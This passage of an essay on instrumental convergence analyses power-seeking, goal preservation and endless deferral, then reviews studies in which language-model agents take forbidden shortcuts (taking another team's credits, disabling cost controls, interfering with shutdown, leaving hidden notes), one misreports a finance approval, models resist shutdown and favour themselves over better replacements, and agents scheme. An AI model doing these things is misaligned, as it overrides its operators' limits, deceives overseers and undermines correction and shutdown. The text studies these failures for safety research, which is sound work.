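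This may seem odd, since an agent that no longer exists has no choices left. Thorstad's summary of Gallow suggests an explanation. An agent can be biased towards keeping its options open without being biased towards maximising the chance that they stay open. The post robot might prefer the corridor to the off switch because the corridor leads to two offices, but it wouldn't necessarily take the safer of two corridors. Both lead to the offices, and its preferences about their other differences may be random.

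Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favourable to the thesis. He treats an agent's position as the set of lotteries it could bring about from there, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. He treats the agent's utilities as random and assumes that any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same assignment with two of the values swapped. He also assumes that no set of values is impossible and that the agent almost certainly cares about something.

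If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Extra money or energy might come close to extending the set in every direction by making the agent better at whatever it tries to do.

Tarsney applies the same reasoning to survival. A destroyed agent cannot affect anything, so it has only one lottery over outcomes. An agent that survives could get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has other options as well.

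He calls this an idealisation, and it may be the point on which he and Gallow disagree. An idle robot still takes up space in the post room, and its parts aren't available to repair another robot. If the agent's goals can depend on such things, destruction makes possible an outcome that survival doesn't, and random desires might favour either. The difference hardly matters to a robot that wants to deliver letters. So the argument that agents would seek survival is stronger for ordinary goals than for truly random ones.

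Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so neither position's set of lotteries contains the other's. Tarsney proves that in some of these cases we can't say which position a random agent would prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets an agent rule out one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. A boost lets an agent raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

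| Agent's values | Expected value of the veto | Expected value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please should take the veto, and one that is hard to please should take the boost. We can't predict an agent's choice without knowing which kind it is.

The thesis that agents will seek power supports a firmer prediction when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome includes nearly every other kind of power. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things an agent might want, such as a quiet life. The thesis might have little predictive value in that world.

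### Does an agent have to keep its goal?

Keeping the goal is the item on Bostrom's list most directly relevant to priority stability. The usual argument is that if the post robot loses its goal of delivering letters, fewer letters will arrive, so a robot with that goal has a reason to protect it.

Southan and colleagues reply that an agent which abandons its goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to it. We can reconstruct their argument as follows:

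1. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has at the time.
2. Until the agent abandons its goal, it can take all the necessary means.
3. Once it has abandoned the goal, it no longer needs to take them.
4. So there need be no moment when it fails to take the means to a goal it has.

Suppose the robot is taking a letter to the third floor when its goal suddenly disappears, and it stops. Stopping is no use to the person waiting for the letter, but the robot was never instrumentally irrational, because it kept driving for as long as it had the goal.

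The argument is weaker if the agent arranges the change of goal in advance. Suppose the letter is due at two o'clock, and at noon the robot can press a button that will erase its goal at one. At noon it still wants the letter to arrive, and leaving the button alone is a means to that end, so by the argument's own principle the robot should not press it.

The argument seems right about goals that simply lapse, but not about changes that an agent chooses while it still has the goal. A defender could say that pressing the button shows that the robot has already given up the goal. But we could say the same of a robot that threw its letter in the bin. If every action against a goal showed that the agent had given it up, no agent could ever be instrumentally irrational.

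What a machine will do can also differ from what rationality requires. Suppose a planner estimates a 90% chance of delivery if the robot leaves the button alone and a 20% chance if it presses it. If the planner picks the plan with the best chance of delivery, the robot won't press the button, whether or not pressing it would be irrational. A different planner might score each plan by the goal the robot will have at the end. If pressing the button replaced the robot's goal with guarding the post room, which it could do perfectly, this planner would score pressing it at 100%. So whether an agent protects its goal depends on whether it scores plans by its present goal or by the one it would have later.

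In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one commenter suspected that the dispute was only about what "goal" means. The commenter was worried about agents that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, who would presumably have refused a pill that made him willing to kill. If having a goal includes this kind of concern for the future, an agent will want to protect its goal. But a system could also have a goal in a weaker sense, as a navigation program has a destination, and not be concerned about losing it.

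An agent can protect its final goal and still accept some new instructions. A robot whose final goal is to deliver one particular letter has a reason to stop the sender from cancelling the delivery. If its final goal is instead to deliver whatever the staff want delivered, it has no such reason, because delivering a letter they have cancelled wouldn't serve that goal.

### From a reason to an action

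Bostrom's statement combines a claim about what would help an agent with a claim about what it will do. Thorstad separates them and argues that the second is much harder to establish. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The catastrophic conclusion also requires showing that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

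An agent with only one goal may also leave a useful resource alone. Suppose the post robot has 70 units of charge and a letter due at noon, and the round trip takes 60 units. Charging fully would raise its chance of completing the trip from 97% to 99%, but stopping to charge would carry a 20% risk of arriving late. The goal of delivering the letter on time gives the robot a reason to charge, but a stronger reason to leave at once.

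How much an agent would risk for a better position depends on how much it would gain. Suppose its present position is worth 0.50 to it and a failed attempt to improve it would leave it with nothing. If the better position is worth 0.80, the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 37.5%. If the better position is worth 0.52, the chance of failure must be below about 4%. An agent might also dislike seeking power, apart from any risk involved, a possibility Tarsney leaves for later work.

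The thesis is therefore mainly a claim about motive. If an agent has a goal for the future and can work out what would help achieve it, the agent will usually have some reason to keep operating and gain resources. The thesis doesn't establish how strong that reason is compared with the agent's other reasons, how much of a resource is enough, or whether getting it would interrupt the work. For example, if the post robot passes a charger while it waits for the lift, it can top up its battery without leaving its task.

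## Whether a means can displace the goal it serves

A robot delivering a letter might charge while it waits for the lift so that it can finish the delivery. If the sender cancels the letter, the robot no longer has that reason to charge. This suggests that an instrumental sub-goal can't destabilise an agent, because the sub-goal has priority only while it helps with the task.

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the everyday example of someone who wants chocolate, plans to drive to a supermarket, and pockets the car keys. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. Driving to the supermarket no longer has a point, so carrying the keys doesn't either, and the person orders a chocolate pizza instead.

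### Borrowed priority

Yudkowsky describes an ideal decision-maker that assigns a utility U only to outcomes. It chooses the action a with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all outcomes o:

EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a)

In his example, a woman with pneumonia has a 90% chance of surviving if her sibling gives her penicillin and a 30% chance otherwise. If her life has a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0, giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3. The penicillin has no utility of its own. If the sibling came to believe that it caused pneumonia, they would no longer want to give it, even though they valued her life as much as before.

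The same formula gives the priority a means gets from the goals it serves. Suppose delivering a letter is worth 10 to the post robot, and charging first raises the chance of delivery from 60% to 90%. Charging is then worth 0.3 × 10, or 3. A means can't raise the chance of success by more than 100 percentage points, so it is never worth more than all the goals it serves combined. But it can be worth more than a single one of them. If charging helps equally with ten such letters, it is worth 30, so the robot has good reason to leave one letter waiting while it charges.

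Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* warns against adding up instrumental values, because the total may count the same value more than once. If the robot must reach both the lift and the third floor to make a delivery worth 10, each step might be worth 10, but the whole trip is still worth only 10. A controller that gave each step its own score and added the scores would favour plans with more steps. The argument for stability therefore applies only to agents that derive the priority of each means from the task.

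### Endless preparation

An agent can value resources purely as a means and still never use them. Suppose its resources grow by 10% a step, and it can spend them on the task at any time. The task's value is proportional to the amount spent, and the agent has a 95% chance of surviving each step. Waiting one step multiplies the expected value by 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045. This factor doesn't depend on how much the agent already has, so waiting always looks better.

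| Steps before spending | Resources if it survives | Chance of surviving | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 60% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 117 | 7.7% | 9.0 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 0.6% | 82 |

An agent that waits at every step never gets any of this value, because it eventually breaks down with its resources unspent. If an agent has a 90% chance of surviving each step, the factor is 0.99 and it acts immediately. Above about 91%, it waits instead, so protecting such an agent from accidents could make it hoard resources rather than do its task.

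The agent's mistake is to assume that it will spend the resources at the next step, when it will wait again. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a man in Purgatory who makes the same mistake. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell, and repeats the offer every evening. He always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. The paper compares this with a puzzle that John Pollock published in 1983 and that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes. The puzzle is when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever.

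Looking further ahead doesn't answer the question. Waiting 50 steps is better than waiting 10, and waiting 101 is better than waiting 100, so the agent has no best plan. Picking almost any date would be better than waiting forever, but the agent also has to keep to that date, even though waiting one more step will still look 4.5% better when it arrives.

Arntzenius and colleagues examine this difficulty with a story about Eve, who can take as many pieces as she likes of an infinitely divided apple. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking one more gives her more apple and never changes whether she can stay. If she decides piece by piece, she takes them all. She could avoid this by binding herself to stop after a million pieces, but a plan she can revise doesn't help, because after a million she still has reason to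 take another.

According to Arntzenius and colleagues, if Eve can't bind herself and is sure that her present choice won't affect her later ones, it is rational for her to take every piece. They blame her expulsion on her inability to bind herself. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) rejects this defence of the decision rule, partly because accepting it has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory.

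A designer has to give the agent a way to do its task by a set date. Blind commitment to the task isn't enough, because an agent can keep postponing the task while still intending to do it. Rao and Georgeff added an axiom that rules out such procrastination, but a designer still has to work out how to build an agent that satisfies it.

### A button that can always wait

In 2013 Yudkowsky described the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off its task forever even though it gains nothing by waiting. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, imagine an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. If it doesn't press the button now, it will be in the same situation at the next step, where it expects either to press the button or to have found an argument that the button will get pressed later. It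 concludes that the button will get pressed either way and sees no harm in waiting. The same reasoning applies at every step, so it never presses the button.

An agent can justify postponing its goal only if it trusts its own later reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares study an agent that departs from its default action only when it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. If the default is to press a button, the agent can justify waiting only by assuming that whatever its later self proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a formal system that trusts all its own proofs in this way can prove anything, including falsehoods.

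An agent that uses standard set theory can't make this assumption, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. It also can't justify obviously safe changes to its own program if the new version would use the same proof system. One partial solution is to give the agent a series of proof systems, each of which lets it trust only the next weaker one. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, the agent can rewrite itself seven times before it runs out of systems.

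A more promising solution allows any number of rewrites but limits what each system trusts the next one to prove. Roughly, the agent can trust proofs of claims that it could check at each point in time, such as "the AI does not destroy the world before time t". "Somebody presses the button by noon" qualifies, but "somebody presses the button eventually" doesn't, because no finite wait could show that it was false.

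The paradox can also arise without formal proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes an endless series of agents that assign probabilities to each other's actions. Without contradicting one another, they can all be certain that somebody will press the button, even though nobody does. One commenter compares this to a proof by induction with no base case, and points out that in a finite series the button does get pressed.

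Another commenter doubts that such endless deferral could happen in real life. A reply defends studying it on the grounds that a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a theory that misses this hasn't captured human reasoning.

The doubt seems justified for the button itself, since even a small risk of breaking down gives the agent a reason to press it now. With a 5% risk at each step, waiting one step is worth only 0.95 times as much as acting. The agent with growing resources faces the same risk and still waits. A deadline would make it act eventually, but if the deadline were 100 steps away, its best plan would be to wait all 100 steps, despite a 99.4% chance of breaking down first. This agent would be calculating correctly, so to get the task done reliably, its designer would have to change how much it values extra resources.

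### Reactions that outlast their reasons

Working out the value of every means from the task takes time, so an agent may store that value. Yudkowsky regards instrumental value as a shortcut of this kind. If B usually leads to C, an agent that wants C can aim for B without working out the consequences again. The shortcut fails in unusual cases. Getting into your car usually helps you reach the supermarket, but not if you get in by tearing off the door with a steam shovel. In such cases, a sensible planner ignores the stored value and works out what would happen.

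An agent that acts automatically on a stored answer may never check whether a step is still needed. Suppose the post robot has such a small battery that it always plans to charge before a round trip to the third floor. After a few weeks, it stores charging as an automatic reaction to being sent there. Technicians then fit a larger battery. A robot that planned each trip afresh would skip the charge, but this one still goes to the charger because the cue, a trip to the third floor, hasn't changed.

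Charging began as an instrumental sub-goal but is now a reactive one, with no link to letter delivery that could weaken it. If the robot makes 12 trips a day and spends 10 minutes charging on each, it wastes two hours a day, even though it still has the goal of delivering letters.

A designer could store the reason with the reaction, so that the robot docks only if it has too little charge for the trip. The reaction would stop by itself once the robot had a larger battery. For reactions whose reasons are harder to write down, the robot could plan every twentieth trip from scratch and delete any reaction it no longer needed, which would limit it to at most twenty unnecessary stops.

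The results of a sub-goal can also outlast it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told language-model agents in a stock-trading simulation first to minimise emissions, as an instrumental goal, and then to maximise profit. In one version, newer models took over from a weaker one ten steps after the goal was due to change. Most recognised the new goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but in the longer runs they failed to sell environmental stocks left by the earlier agent.

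Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the instructions explicitly required the agents to use the whole budget. The agents failed to undo the results of a sub-goal that no longer applied. Their new purchases served the new goal, so this wasn't a stored reaction.

### Means that become ends

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that a motive can become independent of the need that first produced it, which he called functional autonomy. For example, a man who went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after becoming a rich banker. Unlike a stored reaction, such a motive can prompt action without a cue. A robot that only docks in response to a cue does nothing when the cue is absent, but a robot that has charging as a goal in itself might search the building for chargers.

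It can be hard to tell whether a means has become an end or its learned value is slow to fade. Suppose the post robot has learned to value docking because it leads to deliveries, and then the deliveries stop. If each fruitless docking lowers the learned value by 10%, it takes 22 of them to bring the value below a tenth of its original level. A planner would stop docking immediately, while a robot that valued charge for its own sake would never stop. After five dockings, an observer couldn't tell the robot that would never stop from the one that was slowly unlearning. If the designers turned off learning before deploying the robot, the learned value would never fade, and the robot would behave as if docking were an end.

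Menon and colleagues similarly warn that language-model agents may mistake an instrumental goal for their primary one. Their example is a thorough literature review, which serves the goal of completing a successful research project. If every successful project in training included a thorough review, an agent pursuing thorough reviews could earn the same reward as one pursuing good research. Training would then give no reason to expect one agent rather than the other, just as the CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted two different goals.

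Yudkowsky argues that an agent doesn't have to want its means for their own sake. He says a planner devoted only to spreading its genes would eat as a means to that goal, just as people open car doors without valuing open car doors. He is answering people who think such a planner would starve unless it also valued eating. This is a good argument about what an ideal planner needs, but it doesn't establish what training will produce. Yudkowsky himself thinks the human mind doesn't clearly separate means from ends.

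Designers can discourage an agent from valuing a means for its own sake by including training cases where the means doesn't help. If one training run in ten starts with a full battery, a robot that docks anyway wastes time and earns less reward in those runs. A means is therefore most likely to become an end if it helps in nearly every training run. Resources and continued operation are plausible candidates, because they help with so many tasks.

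An agent that values a means for its own sake may still do its task. Suppose the robot values each minute at the charger at 0.1 and a delivery takes 20 minutes. Making the delivery means giving up charger time worth 2 to the robot, so it still delivers a letter worth 10 but leaves one worth 1 in the tray.

### Limits that the task leaves out

A sub-goal can serve the task as stated and still break limits that the instructor took for granted. Clark cites a standard AI textbook's example of a chess machine that blackmails its opponent or hijacks extra computing power. The textbook calls this behavior "a logical consequence of defining winning as the sole objective". Such a machine never puts computing power ahead of winning, so its priorities are stable, but they leave out everything else its designers cared about.

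Suppose the post robot could raise its chance of delivering a letter from 97% to 99% by taking the cleaning robot's battery. If the letter is worth 10, the battery is worth 0.2, and a penalty of 1 for taking it would stop the robot. But if the letter is worth 100, the battery is worth 2 and the robot takes it despite the penalty. A ban on taking batteries would work however valuable the letter was, but only if the designer had thought to include it.

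### Goals with a set level

Some of these problems might be easier to avoid if an agent's goals were bounded, so that each was satisfied at a set level and then released control. Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, bases a stricter proposal on homeostasis, the process by which living things keep quantities such as body temperature within a healthy range. The agent has several objectives, each with a target and a weight w:

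Reward = −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

If the target for the robot's charge is 80 and the weight is 1, raising the charge from 70 to 80 adds 100 to the reward, and raising it from 80 to 90 subtracts 100, because too much charge counts as a failure just as too little does. Once every objective is near its target, the agent can stop acting. Pihlakas argues that this also makes the agent easier to interrupt and correct.

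This is less likely if the target is a maintenance goal, because a robot that must always keep its charge at 80 has a lasting reason to keep running. The formula also uses the squared penalty that made rapid alternation optimal when switching was free. If switching takes time, the agent still needs a latch or another form of persistence. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduced a set of simulated worlds for testing agents on maintenance goals.

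A resource target would keep an agent from preparing forever, but the designer still has to choose a sensible one. If the agent with growing resources stops at five times its starting amount, it prepares for 17 steps and has a 42% chance of surviving that long. If it stops at one and a half times its starting amount, it prepares for five steps and has a 77% chance.

Pihlakas accepts that some instrumental objectives, such as accumulating money, may have no upper limit. For these he recommends diminishing returns, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. This makes endless preparation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the value of the task grows with the square root of the agent's resources, which increase by 10% each step. If the agent has a 95% chance of surviving each step, waiting one step multiplies the expected value by √1.1 × 0.95, or about 0.996, so the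 agent acts now. If the chance is 96%, the factor is about 1.007 and the agent again waits forever.

A ceiling on the value of the task works better. Suppose an agent with resources r has an r/(r + 1) chance of succeeding at the task. If it starts with r = 0.5 and has a 95% chance of surviving each step, its best plan is to wait six steps and then act. The ceiling works here because waiting is also risky. In the procrastination paradox, pressing the button also has a fixed value, but waiting carries no risk.

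Bounded goals help less with the other failures. A reaction that starts charging at 30 and stops at 95 is already bounded, yet it can continue after the reason for it has gone. A robot that wants charge for its own sake would at least stop at the target. But a target doesn't limit which means an agent may use, so an agent that needs 100 paperclips could still steal them.

### Certainty without limit

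A commenter on Pihlakas's post objects that an agent can seek unlimited certainty that it has met a bounded goal. The example is an AI whose only goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. The AI can always make that outcome slightly more probable, for example by building a fortress around the bin. Pihlakas's formula doesn't remove this incentive. With a weight of 1, a 1% chance of being one paperclip short still lowers the expected reward by 0.01.

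A penalty for effort can make the agent stop recounting. Suppose success is worth 1, the agent has a 1% chance of being wrong after its first count, and each further count cuts the remaining chance of error by a factor of 100. A second count is worth 0.0099 and a third is worth 0.000099. If the penalty for each count is 0.001, the agent counts a second time and then stops.

The commenter allows for this by making the AI "lazy", so that it finds every thought and action mildly unpleasant. The AI could still rent a server and run a copy of itself without the laziness. The copy would work to raise the probability from 99.99% to 99.9999% and beyond, while the original did nothing. In the counting example, the original could gain at most 0.0001 from this, so launching the copy would be worthwhile only if the unpleasantness of doing so counted for less than that.

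The commenter assumes that launching the copy has no downside for the agent. Pihlakas disagrees, because the main agent would be responsible for whatever the copy did. If the agent had several objectives, it would also have to consider any harm the copy did to them. He adds that whoever ordered the paperclips may well collect them, so the AI would not have to guard them forever. But he accepts that an agent might create a stronger optimiser, and he describes homeostasis as necessary but not sufficient.

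His reply about other objectives works only if the copy would harm something the agent cares about. A designer could instead have the agent treat the task as complete at 99% certainty. The agent would then have no reason to seek more certainty, but it could still choose the fortress, which would meet the 99% requirement as well as a simple count would. A preference for the least effort would favour counting, but the agent could still delegate the fortress to a copy unless it included the copy's effort in the total.

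## What language models do when a shortcut helps the task

Whether the post robot takes the cleaning robot's battery depends on the value of its letter and the penalty for taking the battery. Nobody specifies these numbers for a language-model agent, so researchers have to give it a task with an available shortcut and see whether it uses the shortcut.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven tasks of this kind. The models worked at a command line in a simulated workplace with files, tools and written policies. Every task had an official route and a shortcut:

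| Task | Official route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Get a ledger through an audit | Reconcile the accounts | Move funds into a restricted reserve |
| Keep cloud services running on a short budget | Scale services and ask for an extension | Take another team's credits |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use the assigned account and ask for priority | Use a more privileged account |
| Roll out an update during maintenance | Check each stage and pause if blocked | Override the maintenance controls |
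| Save a training run before a cost limit ends it | Export the progress and ask for more time | Disable the cost controls |
| Finish an analysis before its machine is retired | Submit it through the official tool | Interfere with the machine's shutdown |
| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Use the approved handover queue | Leave hidden notes for later sessions |

Taking credits and interfering with a shutdown are standard examples of instrumental convergence. For comparison, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also included some shortcuts that help with the task through ordinary rule-breaking.

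Each task came in eight variants, and every model did every variant three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program then checked the state of the files and controls, so the score didn't depend on how a model described its own conduct. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The paper gives most results for the variants as differences in percentage points, from which we can work out these counts:

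| Variant | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| As baseline, but somebody is watching | 6 |
| As baseline, but the policy is vague | 14 |
| As baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| As baseline, but success is critical and the stakes are existential | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
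| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The overall rate of 5.1% covers very different situations. In 18 of the 86 runs where models took the shortcut, it broke no rule. When the policy clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, models took it in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%.

### Usefulness, permission and necessity

A planner stops pursuing a means once it no longer helps, while a robot that values charge for its own sake keeps going to the charger. The two permitted variants test language models for this difference. Both allowed the shortcut, but it helped with the task in only one of them. The number of runs with a shortcut fell from 17 in that variant to 1 in the other, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. A model that wanted credits or continued operation for their own sake would have had the same reason to pursue them in both variants.

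Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the number of runs in which a model took the shortcut from 4 to 37. This suggests that the models took the shortcut to complete the task. But in the other 173 runs they didn't take it, even though it was the only way to finish. The size of the effect also depends on how easily a model could get around the block in these tasks.

Raising the stakes changed nothing. The models completed 98.9% of tasks when the official route was open, so the shortcut could add very little to their chance of success, however much success mattered. The battery did raise the post robot's chance of success, which is why the robot takes it once the letter is valuable enough. None of the variants combined high stakes with a blocked route, where the value of success would make more difference.

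Models took shortcuts more often when shortcuts were permitted or the wording was vague, so clear prohibitions seem to have stopped some models from taking them. Observing the models made almost no difference. Models that were hiding their behaviour might have taken fewer shortcuts when observed, but the baseline had only 4 shortcuts, which left little room for a decrease.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also had three language models read the records of the 86 runs. This audit confirmed that the model being tested took a shortcut for the task in 83 of them. In the other three, the scoring program had probably misread harmless actions. In 74 of the 83 confirmed cases, the model first tried the approved method, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the relevant policy or limits before it acted. In 78, the model's own text linked the shortcut to the task. No human has validated these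 classifications, but they fit the other evidence. The model usually tried the approved method, ran into an obstacle and then went round it.

In two runs of the budget task, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 were both 500 credits short after scaling the services, and only the finance department could approve a transfer from another team. GLM-5.1 moved the credits and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

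Some models also misreported what they had done. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash said that finance had approved an unauthorised transfer. The researchers don't treat such mismatches as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no direct evidence that any model was planning strategically against its users.

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 runs (66.3%) in which a model took the shortcut. The other eight models took it in 2.2% of their runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each, but a model with a true rate of 1.8% would still have about a 5% chance of the same result.

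In a follow-up, the researchers gave the two Gemini models three of the tasks again with the official route blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three changes each reduced that to 4 of 18: reminding the models to report obstacles instead of breaking policy, stating the specific limit in the prompt, and providing a tool for reporting the obstacle and counting that report as a finished task. With the reporting tool, 14 of the 18 runs ended in an accepted report. The samples are small, and most of the remaining shortcuts came from Gemini 3 Flash. Still, the results suggest that a designer can prevent many shortcuts by giving the agent an acceptable way to stop.

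### Shutdown resistance and unclear instructions

The effect of vague policies is relevant to a dispute that began in 2025, when Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research reported that some models resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes their experiment. Thirteen models had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message told them that the next request would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

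In those runs, nobody had told the models to accept shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown came before everything else reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%. However, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) says that Grok 4 still resisted about 90% of the time under a strengthened instruction. Schlatter and colleagues varied the instruction's position as well as its wording, which may account for the difference.

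Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied that unclear instructions could explain the behaviour without any drive to survive. The models had two orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and didn't know which came first. To test this, they ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and made the instructions progressively clearer:

| Instructions | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
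|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly comes before the maths problems | 100% |

They ran each version 1,000 times. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's because it counted any action other than immediate compliance as a failure, even a harmless look at the files. So Gemini's 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that it sabotaged its shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

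With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. Compliance stayed at 100% in all three models when the researchers said that the model would be wiped and replaced. Every model also complied every time when the shutdown order came only after it had submitted its answers. By then, staying on no longer helped with the task, much like the permitted but useless shortcut in *Instrumental Choices*, and the models did not appear to seek it.

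But unclear instructions and instrumental reasoning can both contribute to a model's resistance to shutdown. A model may infer that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, which gives it a reason to resist, and still follow a clear order to shut down because it gives that order more weight. If so, the clearer instructions changed how it ranked its goals but didn't remove its reason to resist. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment is evidence against a strong drive to survive for its own sake, but not against the instrumental drive that the original argument predicted.

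This is more reassuring if developers can state the ranking in advance. If a model takes its goals from its instructions, developers can tell it that certain limits always come first. But they will probably miss some undesirable means if they have to name each one separately. For example, an instruction about shutdown wouldn't necessarily stop a model from taking another team's credits.

The experiment was also somewhat artificial, and the models' reasoning sometimes reflected this. Without an advance warning, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of the runs where it failed to comply at once. With the warning, the share rose to 89%, though there were far fewer such runs. A model that interprets the shutdown message as part of the puzzle may resist shutdown in an attempt to do what the user wants.

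Thorstad adds that most of the remaining resistance came from one of the thirteen models and that the researchers studied only one task. He mainly questions whether the result supports predictions of catastrophe. For priority stability, the experiment is more useful as evidence of excessive persistence. The models kept working on their assigned problems after a new demand should have interrupted them, so their task goal was, if anything, too stable.

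### When a model judges its own replacement

In Schlatter and colleagues' study, resisting shutdown served both survival and the task, so a model could resist for either reason. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to isolate the survival motive by asking a model to choose between two AI systems, one of which was supposed to be the model itself.

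Suppose the system in use scores 80 on a set of tests and its proposed replacement scores 81. The researchers first tell the model that it is the system in use and ask whether to keep that system or switch. Then they repeat the question with the same scores but tell the model that it is the replacement. Either answer may be reasonable for a one-point difference, but it shouldn't depend on the model's role. If the model recommends keeping the old system in the first case and installing the new one in the second, this counts as self-preservation bias.

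The researchers tested 23 models on 1,000 such scenarios. The replacement was always better on average, by up to 5 percentage points. In 13 of the 23 models, the bias appeared in more than 40% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that answers without extended reasoning. The rates didn't simply follow capability or release date. For example, GPT-5.1's rate was 20.3% and GPT-5.2's was 61.3%.

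A model that made each choice at random, with even odds, would show the bias in 25% of scenarios, so zero isn't quite the right baseline for an inconsistent model. It would also make the opposite reversal, arguing against itself in both roles, in another 25%. Migliarini and colleagues found that opposite reversals were extremely rare, so chance can't explain the high rates of bias.

The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than 2 points better. Models often mentioned drawbacks of switching that the scenario didn't include when they played the system in use, but dismissed those drawbacks when they played the replacement. Longer reasoning reduced the bias. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model with adjustable reasoning, the rate fell from 69.8% at the lowest setting to 37.9% at the highest.

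This may not be self-preservation. The prompt assigns the model to one side of an argument, and a model that argued for whichever side it was given would produce the same pairs of answers. Migliarini and colleagues found that the bias was weaker when they described the replacement as a continuation of the model and stronger when they described it as a competitor. That fits a concern for survival, but competitive wording could also encourage a model to argue harder for its assigned side. An experiment could separate these explanations by making the model an adviser hired by one system's supporters. If the bias stayed the same, a concern for survival would explain little of it.

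Tests of agents' actions have found much lower rates. In March 2026, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues published a study of agents in four realistic settings where they could scheme, meaning covertly pursue a goal that nobody had assigned. These goals included self-preservation, acquiring resources and protecting the agent's existing goals. According to Elstner, the agents' normal rate of scheming was close to zero. The only exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed in 3% of runs in one setting. The researchers could produce high rates by adding prompts designed to encourage independence and goal-directed behaviour, but prompts from real agent products rarely had this effect.

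These low rates don't contradict the bias Migliarini and colleagues found, because recommending a system is much easier than secretly acting to save it. We also can't compare them directly with the 5.1% in *Instrumental Choices*, which counted shortcuts whether or not the models hid them.

### How the tendency changes during training

Most recent models learn partly by reinforcement learning. In one common form, a program checks a model's answers to maths or coding problems and rewards the correct ones. According to Chin, researchers at Palisade suggested that this could teach models to work around obstacles, since the reward depends on the final answer and not on whether the model followed every instruction.

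He and colleagues (2025) built the InstrumentalEval benchmark to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It contains 76 written scenarios on topics such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second model judges whether each answer contains instrumental reasoning. Comparing finished models on such a benchmark isn't enough to show whether reinforcement learning causes a difference, because the models usually differ in many other ways.

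Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, instead followed one model through its training. The developers of OLMo-3 have published saved copies, or checkpoints, from different stages. The 7-billion-parameter version learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning. The researchers ran 16 checkpoints on He and colleagues' scenarios:

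| Checkpoint | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
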